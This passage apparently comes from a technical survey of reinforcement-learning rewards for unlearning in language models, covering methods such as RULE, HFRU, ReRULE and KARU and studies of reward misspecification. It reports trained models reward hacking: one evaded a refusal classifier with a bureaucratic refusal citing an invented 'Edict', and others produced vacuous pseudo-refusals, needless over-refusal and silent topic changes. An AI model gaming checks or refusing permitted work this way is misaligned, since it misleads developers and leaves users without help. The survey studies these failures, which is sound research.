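Unlike RULE, this scheme checks for the true answer before it checks for a refusal, and it gives no extra reward for naming the person. But it rewards some invented answers. If the true answer is "The person currently resides in Vancouver", then "Her home is in Berlin" gets 0.5 because it shares the word "in". "Her home is in Vancouver" could also get 0.5 if the check for the true answer requires the whole sentence to match.

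Guang and colleagues draw their boundary prompts from the retain set, using about 27 percent of it. The table shows the larger Qwen model's results with and without these prompts. Accuracy is in percent, and overlap is ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Original model | ASRU | ASRU without boundary prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forgotten people: accuracy | 55.0 | 30.8 | 26.4 |
| Forgotten people: overlap | 0.600 | 0.398 | 0.225 |
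| Retained people: accuracy | 51.6 | 53.7 | 29.0 |
| Retained people: overlap | 0.570 | 0.540 | 0.227 |
| Real celebrities: accuracy | 78.6 | 74.6 | 70.2 |
| Real celebrities: overlap | 0.430 | 0.398 | 0.275 |
| Quality of refusals (0 to 5) | – | 3.01 | 4.18 |

As with RULE, removing the boundary prompts improved forgetting but badly damaged retention. The figures for retained people may overstate how well the full method preserves knowledge, because it trained on some of the people in that test. But the overlap score for celebrities, who weren't in the boundary set, also fell much further without the boundary prompts.

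But this time refusal quality rose. The judge scores only answers to forget prompts, where a model that refuses everything is always right, so over-suppression can look like an improvement to anyone who checks only those prompts.

Guang and colleagues then replaced boundary prompts with unrelated material. The overlap score for retained people fell from 0.54 to 0.50 when they replaced half the prompts, and to 0.30 when they replaced all of them, which is not far above the score with no boundary prompts. This experiment gives better evidence than RULE's that boundary prompts need to resemble the forget prompts.

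The refusals remain mediocre. On the same five-point scale, they scored 2.98 for fitting the question when rated by GPT-4o-mini, 2.07 by GPT-5.1, 1.30 by Claude 4.5 and 2.33 by human raters. A wrong guess earns 1 to 2 points and a stock refusal 3 to 4, so the model evidently still guessed quite often. The score rose to 4.54 when the share of people to forget increased to 10 percent, then fell to 2.77 at 15 percent, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

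### Saying "animal" instead of "dog"

Instead of refusing, a model can acceptably replace a forbidden answer with a true but more general description. HFRU, the method in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026), rewards such descriptions. It trains a model to stop recognising dogs and elephants in pictures and to call them animals.

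HFRU changes only the vision encoder, the part of the model that converts an image into a form the language part can use. Jia and colleagues chose this because a model that has only learned to avoid a name may still recognise the face. Such a model might decline to say who is in a photograph but answer "yes" when asked whether the photograph shows Alex Ferguson, the former football manager.

Training again has two stages. The model first learns from captions with the wrong animal, such as a picture of a dog described as a rabbit, which weakens the link between the image and the word. GRPO then applies this reward to pictures of the target:

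$$r(y)=-\lambda_1\cdot(\text{mentions of the target or a synonym})+\lambda_2\cdot[y\text{ contains a more general word}]$$

For pictures of other things, an answer earns 1 if it contains a suitable keyword and 0 otherwise. All of these checks use word lists, so the reward is verifiable. With the weights for animals, $\lambda_1=0.3$ and $\lambda_2=0.5$, some possible captions for a picture of a dog would score as follows:

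| Caption | Reward |
|---|---:|
| An animal is lying on the grass. | +0.5 |
| An animal, probably a dog, is lying on the grass. | +0.2 |
| A rabbit is lying on the grass. | 0 |
| A dog is lying on the grass. The dog is brown. | −0.6 |

The bonus addresses the ideal removal reward's failure to favour true answers over false ones. Here, the caption with "animal" scores 0.5 more than the one with "rabbit". Jia and colleagues set the KL weight β to 0.01, so the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of "animal" over "rabbit" by $e^{50}$. The trained model should therefore give the general answer even if the original model hardly ever did.

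They use the same formula to prove that the bonus makes false descriptions less likely. The proof assumes that a false description never contains the general word. A false description such as "A rabbit, a small furry animal" breaks this assumption and would receive the bonus.

For faces, the general word that HFRU rewards is "sorry". A description such as "a man in a suit" earns nothing, so HFRU is in effect rewarding refusal. The model had to forget three public figures, including Ferguson, and still name seven others.

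Jia and colleagues tested each part of the reward by leaving it out. The table shows percentages for Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier Alibaba model with three billion parameters. A false name means the model was shown a picture of the target and confidently named a specific wrong animal or person.

| Reward | Animals: target not named | Animals: false name | Faces: target not confirmed in yes/no questions | Faces: false name | Faces: others correctly named |
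|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 80.6 |
| Full reward | 99.3 | 0.3 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 99.7 |
| No penalty for the target | 78.8 | 1.8 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 99.6 |
| No bonus for the general word | 97.8 | 27.0 | 81.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| No reward for other pictures | 99.0 | 0.3 | 93.3 | 0.7 | 80.6 |

The bonus has the most striking effect. Without it, the model still stopped naming the three people, but it gave somebody else's name for almost every photograph of them. The supervised stage had trained it to give wrong names, and the penalty alone did not discourage this.

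Jia and colleagues take the last row as proof that the reward for other pictures preserves knowledge. But the original model also named the other seven people 80.6 percent of the time, so on this test the reward trained the model to name them more reliably than before rather than preventing a loss. Without the reward, correct answers to yes/no questions about the other people did fall, from 99.3 percent in the original model to 85.4 percent.

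These retention figures are also easier to achieve than RWKU's. For a picture of a house, any caption containing "place" or "room" counts as correct, both in training and in the test. Because of the cost, Jia and colleagues didn't repeat their runs, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

The evidence for forgetting is stronger. HFRU trained the model on photographs, cartoons and paintings, but the model also failed to name the target animals in 99.5 percent of sketches, a style not used in that training. When Jia and colleagues trained the language part along with the vision encoder, forgetting on yes/no questions became much worse. They suggest this happened because it was easier for training to change the model's words than what it recognised.

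Training only the vision encoder also limits what HFRU can remove. A question without a picture never passes through the encoder, so the Qwen2.5-VL model will answer written questions about Ferguson's career exactly as it did before.

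## Why does a correct reward sometimes teach nothing?

RULE, ASRU and HFRU all prepare the model before reinforcement learning, because a reward can only strengthen answers that the model already gives some of the time. Suppose a model names Richard Bachman every time someone asks for Stephen King's pseudonym. A reward for leaving out the name may be correct, but every sampled answer gets the same score, so the model learns nothing.

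The formula for the ideal policy doesn't show this problem because it uses exact probabilities. In the formula, a harmless answer with a probability of one in a million still becomes the usual answer if the penalty on everything else is strong enough. In practice, training would have to sample about a million answers to find it once.

### How often a group is informative

GRPO compares each answer's score with the average of its group, so a group needs at least one good answer and one bad one. Call an answer clean if it scores 1 rather than 0, and let q be the probability of a clean answer and G the size of the group. If the answers are independent, all of them are clean with probability q^G and none are with probability (1 − q)^G. The probability that a group is informative is therefore

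$$1-q^G-(1-q)^G$$

| Clean answers | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 96.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 27.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Larger groups help less than they appear to in the table. When clean answers are rare, a group four times as large is nearly four times as likely to be informative, but it also takes four times as many samples. If 1 in 1,000 answers is clean, we expect about 32 clean answers in 32,000 samples, whatever the group size.

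A question that the model answers cleanly 99 percent of the time produces as few informative groups as one it answers cleanly 1 percent of the time. Having few informative groups does no harm once the model has learned what to do, but sampling those answers still takes computing time.

### What happens without a warm start

Zhang and colleagues tested how much RULE's supervised stage matters by leaving it out. The table shows RWKU scores for Llama 3 8B. A lower forget score means less knowledge of the target remains.

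| Training | Forget score | Neighbour knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Supervised stage only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| GRPO only | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| GRPO only, with an instruction to forget the target | 44.2 | 65.5 |
| Supervised stage, then GRPO | 27.7 | 73.7 |

The supervised stage alone lowered the forget score by about 20 points, and GRPO alone lowered it by 5.5. Together they lowered it by 49, far more than the sum. We would expect this if the supervised stage produces refusals that the reward can then strengthen.

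The run with an instruction supports the same explanation. The model received no examples of refusals, but a system prompt told it to forget the target while it generated answers for training. Forgetting improved about two thirds as much as with the full method, but the model lost more neighbour knowledge.

However, the comparison may overstate the effect of sampling. Without the supervised stage, the KL penalty would naturally use the original model as its reference, and so would discourage refusals.

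Even without refusals, the model would have learned from some groups, because RULE gives half credit for naming the target. But it would have learned to mention King more often, not to refuse.

Balbastre and colleagues, at the University of Valencia, made a broader comparison using ten people, four rewards and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They stopped a run after its first pass through the prompts if 5 percent or fewer of its groups contained different scores, and counted the remaining runs as having learned. These are the numbers of people, out of ten, for whom a run learned without a warm start:

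| Model size (parameters) | Word list | Word list that also discourages refusals | Judge | Reward for refusing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.5 billion | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 billion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a warm start, every run learned, for all ten people, at every size and with every reward.

The judge gives full marks to a useful answer about the broader subject that reveals nothing about the person. It gives partial credit to some other answers, such as an unhelpful one that doesn't leak. But it checks for leaks first and gives any leak a 0, so when eight answers all leak, they all score the same despite the partial credit.

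Even the single success at 3 billion parameters is doubtful. That run passed the 5 percent test, but the trained model still revealed facts about the person in 98 percent of its answers to new questions. The two successful runs at 1.5 billion parameters leaked facts in about 3 percent of answers.

Balbastre and colleagues suggest that the larger models concentrate more of their probability on answers about the target. If so, reinforcement learning is hardest to get started on the models that have learned the most about a person, where removal also matters most.

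Pilot runs using the word-list reward with groups of 16 and 32 also failed on the two larger models. For a reward of 0 or 1, the 5 percent threshold corresponds to a clean-answer rate of about 1 in 160 for groups of eight and 1 in 620 for groups of 32, assuming all prompts are equally difficult. If the pilots failed by the same test, clean answers were probably rarer than 1 in 620. A full run at the paper's settings samples roughly 4,800 answers, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 would give the model about five clean answers to learn from.

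Such low rates are plausible for long answers. Suppose an answer has ten sentences and each has an even chance of avoiding every term on the list. If the sentences were independent, the whole answer would avoid them all in only one of every 1,024 attempts, on average.

GRPO can also learn from score differences that don't matter. It divides by the group's standard deviation, so if a classifier gives eight nearly identical answers scores that differ only in the fourth decimal place, the advantages are nearly as large as they would be for a real difference. Balbastre and colleagues therefore rounded the scores from their refusal classifier to two decimals.

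### How the warm start shapes the result

For their warm start, Balbastre and colleagues set aside a tenth of the questions about each person and had a language model answer them by shifting to a related general subject. A question about Bruce Lee's martial art, for example, might get a few sentences on martial arts in general. They fine-tuned the model on these answers until more than 10 percent of its sampled answers earned full marks from the judge. At 10 percent, 57 percent of groups of eight would contain both a full-mark answer and a lower-scoring one.

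The warm start made such answers possible but did not make them the model's default. When the 7-billion-parameter model always chose its most probable next token, it still revealed facts about the person in a median of about 98 percent of its answers. Reinforcement learning with the judge cut this to about 2 percent.

The same calculation helps explain why ASRU's steering produced enough refusals for GRPO to learn from. With refusals in 5 to 8 percent of answers, between a third and a half of groups of eight answers would contain at least one refusal.

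A warm start requires someone to write the answers the model should give, so it loses one advantage of reinforcement learning. It also influences which behaviour the reward strengthens. A word list gives the same score to a refusal, a change of subject and a false answer, so training tends to strengthen whichever the model already produces most often.

Balbastre and colleagues' results at 1.5 billion parameters show how large this influence can be. They used the word list that also discourages refusals. The table gives the median percentage of answers to new questions that fall into each category, and an answer can belong to more than one.

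| Starting point | Useful on the broader subject | Refuses or avoids the topic | Reveals facts about the person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| After warm start | 97.5 | 37.5 | 31 |

The same reward led to almost opposite behaviour from different starting points. The warm start made the model much more useful but also made it leak far more. A developer who compared only the two reward functions could easily credit the reward with an effect of the warm start.

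The warm start also affects the comparison between rewards, because it taught the model to give the kind of answer the judge rates highly, and the judge was used to decide when to end the warm start. So, as Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge, the judge's good results don't show that it would be the best reward from a neutral starting point.

A warm start can teach harmful habits too, such as the needless refusals in RULE and the false names in HFRU.

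### Reusing the hard cases

Even after a warm start, a model learns some questions much faster than others. In *Replay What Matters*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that many of RULE's questions soon earned consistently high scores, so their answers had advantages near zero. Other questions scored low for most of the training. The model could still learn from these, but RULE discarded their answers after one use.

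Two examples come from a test on *Harry Potter*. The model should refuse to say how long Snape has taught at Hogwarts, but it should still name the dragon that Hagrid kept illegally. Both questions are difficult because they are close to the boundary between what the model should refuse and what it should answer.

Their method, ReRULE, keeps RULE's reward and supervised stage and adds a store of hard cases:

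1. During ordinary GRPO training, the software stores every group whose average reward is below a threshold, usually 0.4.
2. Once the store is large enough and training has passed a set step, the software starts drawing old groups from it.
3. Each later step performs the usual update on new answers, then a second update on the stored ones.

The stored answers come from an earlier version of the policy, so the second update weights each one by how much its probability has changed:

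$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the model had a 0.02 probability of producing a refusal when it was generated and has a 0.05 probability now, the refusal's weight is 2.5. The software clips and normalises these weights so that a few answers can't dominate the update. The method added only 4 to 11 percent to training time because it doesn't have to generate the stored answers again.

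ReRULE can't help if the model never produces a good answer. The second update multiplies each weight by the answer's advantage, and if every answer in a stored group scored 0, the advantages are all zero. The algorithm applies a threshold of 0.4 to each group's average reward, although Pang and colleagues say that this threshold stores only cases with a reward of 0. A group with one perfect answer and seven zeros averages 0.125, so it is also stored. ReRULE's gains must come from mixed groups like this, where it can learn from a rare success more than once.

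The clearest gain was on MUSE-Books, a benchmark that tests whether a model has forgotten the *Harry Potter* books. Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and varied what went into the store. Lower is better for the two forgetting scores. The original model's utility was 55.2.

| Groups in the store | Forgetting: exact text | Forgetting: facts | Utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (RULE) | 0.0 | 1.4 | 46.3 |
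| Random | 0.0 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| Average below 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 56.2 |
| Average below 0.6 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 52.3 |
| Average below 1.0 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 53.7 |

Replaying random groups made no difference to utility, so extra updates alone don't explain the gain. All three thresholds raised utility, including the loosest, which leaves out only groups with perfect scores. A threshold of 1.0 did better than 0.6 on both exact text and utility, although Pang and colleagues conclude that a looser threshold gives worse results. Leaving out questions the model has already mastered may matter more than choosing the hardest of the rest.

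ReRULE's 9.9-point improvement may partly reflect a weak baseline, which was a rerun of RULE. Zhang and colleagues reported a utility of 55.6 for RULE with the same base model and benchmark, only 0.6 below ReRULE's best result.

ReRULE produced smaller gains or none on the other benchmarks. On RWKU, it lowered the forget score from 27.7 to 24.2 and left neighbour knowledge almost unchanged (74.1 compared with 73.7), but naturalness fell from 89.1 to 82.1. On TOFU, it tied with RULE on forgetting and scored slightly lower on utility. Pang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of hard cases in TOFU. But by their measure, 47.5 percent of its cases were hard, compared with 67.5 percent in MUSE-Books, so there were plenty to replay.

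### Scoring individual words

A reward can also teach slowly because it doesn't show which part of an answer was wrong. *What Should LLMs Forget* reports that words carrying facts make up only about 9 percent of the tokens in Llama 3's answers to RWKU's forget questions.

Giving the other 91 percent the same score makes the signal noisy, but not necessarily wrong. A word like "novels" appears in both good and bad answers, so over many samples the updates that raise and lower its probability partly cancel out. The paper's measurements on questions about King suggest this happens. After RULE training, the model's predictions had changed about three times as much (measured by KL divergence) at positions where a fact was due as at other positions.

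The paper's method, KARU, gives each token its own reward. It starts from the aim of making the model predict each token as a model that had never seen the facts would. Minimising the KL divergence between the two models' predictions leads to this ideal reward for token $v$:

$$r^*(v)=-\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ideal}}(v)}$$

If the current model gives "Richard" a probability of 0.9 and the ideal model would give it 0.001, the reward is about −6.8. Nobody has the ideal model, so KARU uses only the reward's sign. On a forget question, a token that carries a fact gets −1, a token in a refusal gets +1, and all others get 0. KARU reverses the signs on a retain question.

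To find the facts, the software runs the forget questions and their answers through a program that recognises names of people, places and organisations. This produces another list, so the reward is verifiable, but the list would probably still miss a description like "the telekinetic schoolgirl".

The paper describes the update in two ways. Its main formula uses each token's own reward, while its analysis of training adds up the rewards from each token to the end of the answer. For "He published several novels as Richard Bachman", with each word as one token, the difference is considerable:

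| Word | Whole-answer score | Own reward | Sum to the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| several | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| novels | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Richard | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bachman | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Training discourages only the name when each token is trained on its own reward. Adding the rewards of all later tokens makes training discourage "several" more than "Bachman". There is a reason to add them, since earlier words can lead up to the name, but then only the words after the last fact are not penalized.

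KARU has two other parts. One is a training term that flattens the model's predictions where a fact would appear, so that it doesn't replace one confident answer with another. In a test, Llama 3 was about as uncertain about real facts as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens, and about invented facts as if it were choosing among 52. Flattening brings its predictions about King closer to those for invented facts. The other part trains the model more often on retain questions that are close to the target. In the table, the parts are added one at a time, using GRPO on Llama 3 8B.

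| Training | Forget score | Neighbour knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|
| RULE | 32.5 | 71.9 |
| With token rewards | 25.6 | 70.4 |
| With flattening as well | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| With closer retain questions as well (KARU) | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Under GRPO, token rewards account for most of the improvement and slightly reduce neighbour knowledge. Under Proximal Policy Optimization, they lowered the forget score by only 2.6 points, and the score on adversarial prompts rose from 34.2 to 39.0. The complete method also improved forgetting on two other models. The forget score fell from 43.5 to 29.0 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 33.8 to 27.0 on a smaller Llama, and each model lost about 3 points in neighbour knowledge.

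As with ReRULE, the size of KARU's improvement depends on the baseline. KARU scored 22.6, which is 9.9 points better than the paper's run of RULE (32.5) but only 5.1 points better than the result Zhang and colleagues published (27.7). Their Reinforce++ version of RULE also scored 22.6, although it kept less neighbour knowledge than KARU (64.2 compared with 71.1).

Token rewards could also help when every answer leaks. KARU's main formula doesn't compare answers, so even if all eight name Bachman, the −1 would make his name less likely. If GRPO first subtracts a group average, as it normally does, some of this signal would disappear. The paper doesn't test whether token rewards can replace a warm start, because its training begins with RULE's refusal-trained model.

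## How can a model earn the reward without doing what was meant?

Reward misspecification is a gap between what a reward measures and what its designer wanted, and reward hacking is behaviour that scores well by exploiting such a gap. If a reward relies on a word list that includes "Richard Bachman" but misses "Dick Bachman", the reward is misspecified, and a model that learns to answer "Dick Bachman" is reward hacking. The model doesn't need to intend this, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

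### When a simplified reward can mislead

Most rewards are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the developer cares about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when raising a proxy could make a model worse. Let $J$ be the average reward a policy earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi)>J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi')$$

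Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then improve the score but worsen the behaviour.

Suppose a developer values a useful general answer at 1, a refusal at 0.5 and a leak at 0. A perfect word list, which catches every leak, would score these answers 1, 1 and 0. It never scores a worse answer above a better one, but it can still put two policies in the wrong order:

| Policy | True reward | Word-list reward |
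|---|---:|---:|
| Useful answer 75% of the time, leak 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always refuses | 0.5 | 1 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy reward can be hacked. If policies can mix answers in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

For a single prompt, the proof works much like the example. Under the true reward, refusing is as good as giving useful answers half the time and leaking the other half. Under the word list, refusing scores the same as always giving useful answers. Any mixture between these two, such as 75 percent useful answers and 25 percent leaks, is therefore better than refusing under the true reward but scores lower under the word list.

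The theorem shows only that hacking is possible, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to it. They conclude that developers have to limit either the training or the policies it can reach. A KL penalty is one way to do this.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition, under which a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it does worse on the true reward than some base policy. If the base policy is an original model that always leaks, a model that always refuses raises the true reward from 0 to 0.5, so its refusals wouldn't count as hacking, even though they would disappoint a developer who wanted useful answers.

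### Four rewards for the same task

The University of Valencia study by Balbastre and colleagues compares what models learn from different rewards when everything else stays the same. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 to forget ten people from RWKU, including Bruce Lee, Karl Marx and Marlon Brando. They used four rewards, each with and without a warm start, for a total of 320 runs.

Let $F$ be 1 if an answer contains no listed term and 0 otherwise. Let $P$ be the probability that the answer is a refusal, according to a classifier from garak, an open-source tool for testing the security of language models. The rewards are:

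| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Word list | $F$ |
| Word list that also discourages refusals | $0.4F+0.6(1-P)F$ |
| Judge | 0 if the classifier detects a refusal, otherwise the judge's score |
| Reward for refusing | $P$ |

The word lists come from PURGE. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, answers five yes/no questions about each answer, and a program turns its verdicts into a score by applying the first rule that fits:

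| Verdict | Score |
|---|---:|
| Reveals information about the person | 0 |
| Is still organised around the person | 0.1 |
| Is evasive but useful | 0.2 |
| Is evasive and not useful | 0 |
| Is not useful | 0.4 |
| Is useful but not on a related broader subject | 0.6 |
| Is useful and on a related broader subject | 1 |

Here is how four answers to the question about Stephen King's pseudonym would score if the list contained "Richard Bachman" and the classifier and judge made no mistakes:

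| Answer | Word list | Word list that discourages refusals | Judge | Reward for refusing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Richard Bachman. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He wrote as Dick Bachman. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I can't help with that. | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| A paragraph on why novelists use pen names | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second reward discourages refusals less than its formula suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If seven of eight sampled answers contain "Richard Bachman" and the eighth is a refusal, GRPO reinforces the refusal equally whether it scores 1 or 0.4. The lower score matters only when another answer in the group avoids the listed terms without appearing to refuse.

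Balbastre and colleagues tested what the models had learned by asking each one 60 held-out questions about its target and recording its most probable answer. GPT-5.6-luna, which was not used in training, labelled the answers. It and the training judge are both OpenAI models, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Each combination of person, model size, reward and starting point had only one run, so we can't separate differences between people from chance differences between training runs.

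### What the trained models did

The table shows the results after a warm start, as median percentages of answers across the ten people. An answer can have more than one label, so a row can add up to more than 100.

| Reward | Parameters | Useful on the broader subject | Reveals facts about the person | Refuses or avoids the topic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word list | 0.5 billion | 5.8 | 2.5 | 98.3 |
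| | 1.5 billion | 1.7 | 0.8 | 99.2 |
| | 3 billion | 60.0 | 32.5 | 73.3 |
| | 7 billion | 95.8 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Word list that discourages refusals | 0.5 billion | 90.8 | 57.5 | 20.0 |
| | 1.5 billion | 97.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| | 3 billion | 95.0 | 45.0 | 32.5 |
| | 7 billion | 97.5 | 36.7 | 45.8 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 98.3 | 0.8 | 70.8 |
| | 1.5 billion | 99.2 | 3.3 | 60.8 |
| | 3 billion | 98.3 | 1.7 | 82.5 |
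| | 7 billion | 98.3 | 1.7 | 77.5 |
| Reward for refusing | 0.5 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| | 1.5 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| | 3 billion | 6.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| | 7 billion | 9.2 | 6.7 | 95.0 |

The plain word list failed in two ways. The two smaller models refused or avoided nearly every question, while the two larger ones said more but also leaked more of the targeted content.

The models' starting points probably explain much of this. After the warm start but before GRPO, the smallest model already refused or avoided 40 percent of questions, compared with 10 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, 8 percent at 3 billion and none at 7 billion. The largest model therefore had few refusals for the reward to strengthen. Length may also matter, because a five-word refusal is much less likely to contain a listed term than a long answer about martial arts. Refusals would then earn a higher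 average reward even though the list doesn't check for them.

Results also varied widely with the word list. At 3 billion parameters, the share of useful answers ranged from about 20 to 85 percent across the middle half of the ten people.

Discouraging refusals in the smallest model raised useful answers from 6 to 91 percent, but it also raised leaks from 2.5 to 57.5 percent. The reward pushed the model to say more about the subject but still relied on the word list to catch leaks.

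Only the judge's reward produced useful answers with little leakage at every model size. The reward for refusing mostly produced refusals, as intended, and led to more leakage than the judge's reward only in the largest model.

### Two answers the classifier got wrong

Two of the rewards depend on the refusal classifier in opposite directions, and Balbastre and colleagues found an exploit for each.

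The first came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained, without a warm start, on the word list that discourages refusals. When asked how the Industrial Revolution had influenced Karl Marx's views on capitalism, it produced an apology and a claim that, as an AI, it had to follow rules such as an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security", followed by a description of its role as an assistant and an offer to help with other topics. This is plainly a refusal, but the classifier missed it. A refusal that the classifier recognises earns 0.4, while one it misses can earn close to 1, so training can favour long, bureaucratic refusals over short, plain ones.

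The second exploit came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to refuse questions about Marlon Brando. Asked how his method acting had influenced the film industry, it replied "This method is transformative." The classifier accepted this as a refusal, although the reply never mentions being unable to answer and even agrees with the question's premise. The auditing judge might also label such a reply a refusal, because that label also covers avoiding the topic. Some of the largest model's 95 percent in the table may therefore be replies like this.

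Balbastre and colleagues say these shortcuts depended on the target, but don't report how common the shortcuts were. The examples show that the same classifier can err in both directions, and that training can strengthen whichever error earns more reward.

### Why the benchmark scores looked alike

RWKU's forget score fell under all four rewards. At 3 billion parameters, the median fall was 0.32 with the word list, 0.22 with the word list that discourages refusals, 0.22 with the judge and 0.26 with the reward for refusing. A developer who looked only at these numbers would choose the plain word list, but models trained with it leaked facts in about a third of answers in the separate audit. Of the two rewards with a median fall of 0.22, one produced leaks in 45 percent of answers and the other in about 2 percent.

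A model can earn the reward without doing what was meant partly because the score that Jin and colleagues chose for RWKU counts only words from the reference answer. A refusal, a lecture on martial arts and "This method is transformative" can therefore all score near zero.

Training and the audit also used only direct questions, whereas RWKU adds fill-in-the-blank and adversarial prompts. When rewarded for refusing, the 1.5-billion-parameter model refused or avoided every audit question for the median person, but its forget score fell by only 0.02. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by 0.04. These models had probably learned to refuse questions but still completed sentences, as Jin and colleagues saw with supervised refusal training. Benchmark scores can therefore change little when behaviour changes a lot, and can also be similar for models that behave very differently.

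*Learning What to Forget* (2026) selects models by their neighbour score minus their forget score. This catches a model that refuses everything, because both scores fall to zero. But this difference can't show whether a model that keeps its neighbour knowledge responds to questions about the target with refusals, false answers or useful general information.

### Problems with the judge's reward

The judge-trained models refused or avoided the topic in 61 to 83 percent of their answers, although nearly all their answers were useful on the broader subject. Most answers must therefore have received both labels. For example, an answer can give useful information about martial arts while avoiding a question about Bruce Lee.

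The auditing judge also checked whether each answer helped with the question the user had asked. At the three smaller model sizes, the median share of answers that helped was at most 2.5 percent. Some of this unhelpfulness is unavoidable, because the direct answer is often the fact the model should forget. But the reward also favours changing the subject and discourages the model from telling the user it has done so.

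Suppose the model answered, "I can't discuss Bruce Lee, but here is some background on martial arts." This would score 0 if the classifier called it a refusal. If not, it could still score at most 0.2, because refusals and apologies count as evasive under the judge's instructions. The same background without the opening clause could score 1. The safe-completion reward that Yuan and colleagues describe encourages honesty more in this case, because it gives credit for explaining why the model can't help.

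The judge's questions also don't cover whether an answer is true. They cover whether it is useful, which the instructions define as "concrete, coherent, educational, or practical". For example, a published answer about Bruce Lee's martial art received full marks for several sentences on martial arts in general. It mentioned "Kyon and Japanese martial artists", gave *The Last Samurai* as an example of a karate film, listed *The Karate Kid* twice and stopped mid-sentence. Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that the answer is generic and contains questionable details.

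The audit, like the warm start, favours the judge's reward, because the audit's measure of usefulness reflects the judge's criteria for a good answer. A developer who wanted refusals could reasonably prefer the reward for refusing, at least for the three smaller models.

These runs also lasted at most 150 training steps. In longer experiments with other judges, quality began to fall only after about 200 steps. Step counts aren't directly comparable between experiments, but the low leakage here doesn't show that the judge's reward would remain reliable under longer training.

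### What longer training does to a judge

The longer experiments use rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a judge applies to each answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer medical and science questions. The training reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge considered met. A panel of three stronger models then checked the judge's decisions but did not influence training.

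They wanted to know how much of the apparent progress was real. Every 25 steps, they found the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the last check and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
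| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

With the weaker judge, most of the new credits were wrong by the end of training. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

Before training, the weaker judge wrongly credited criteria in only about 10 percent of its medical decisions. An error rate measured on ordinary answers can therefore be misleading, because training produces more of the kinds of answers that the judge gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that RULE's refusal detector agrees with human labels 95 percent of the time, but this is reassuring only if it also holds for the trained model's answers.

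In about a third of the judges' mistakes, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit to an answer that met only one. In another fifth, the judge gave credit to an answer that was merely on the right topic. The stronger judge made only about a seventh as many mistakes, with similar proportions of each kind.

A stronger judge didn't fix the rubric itself. When the panel used the rubrics to compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge and from the original model, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same three models judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

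Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 percent depended on correctness or on leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should include, but not every way it could go wrong. The evidence is correlational, and the panel could share some of the judges' errors.

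Removal is unusual because its main requirement is that something be absent. The judge in the Valencia study handles that requirement well, but it has no criterion for false statements, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy may suffer when little of the reward depends on it.

### Ways to make a rubric harder to exploit

If the same criteria apply at every step, training can keep strengthening the same shortcut. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step. It grades all answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

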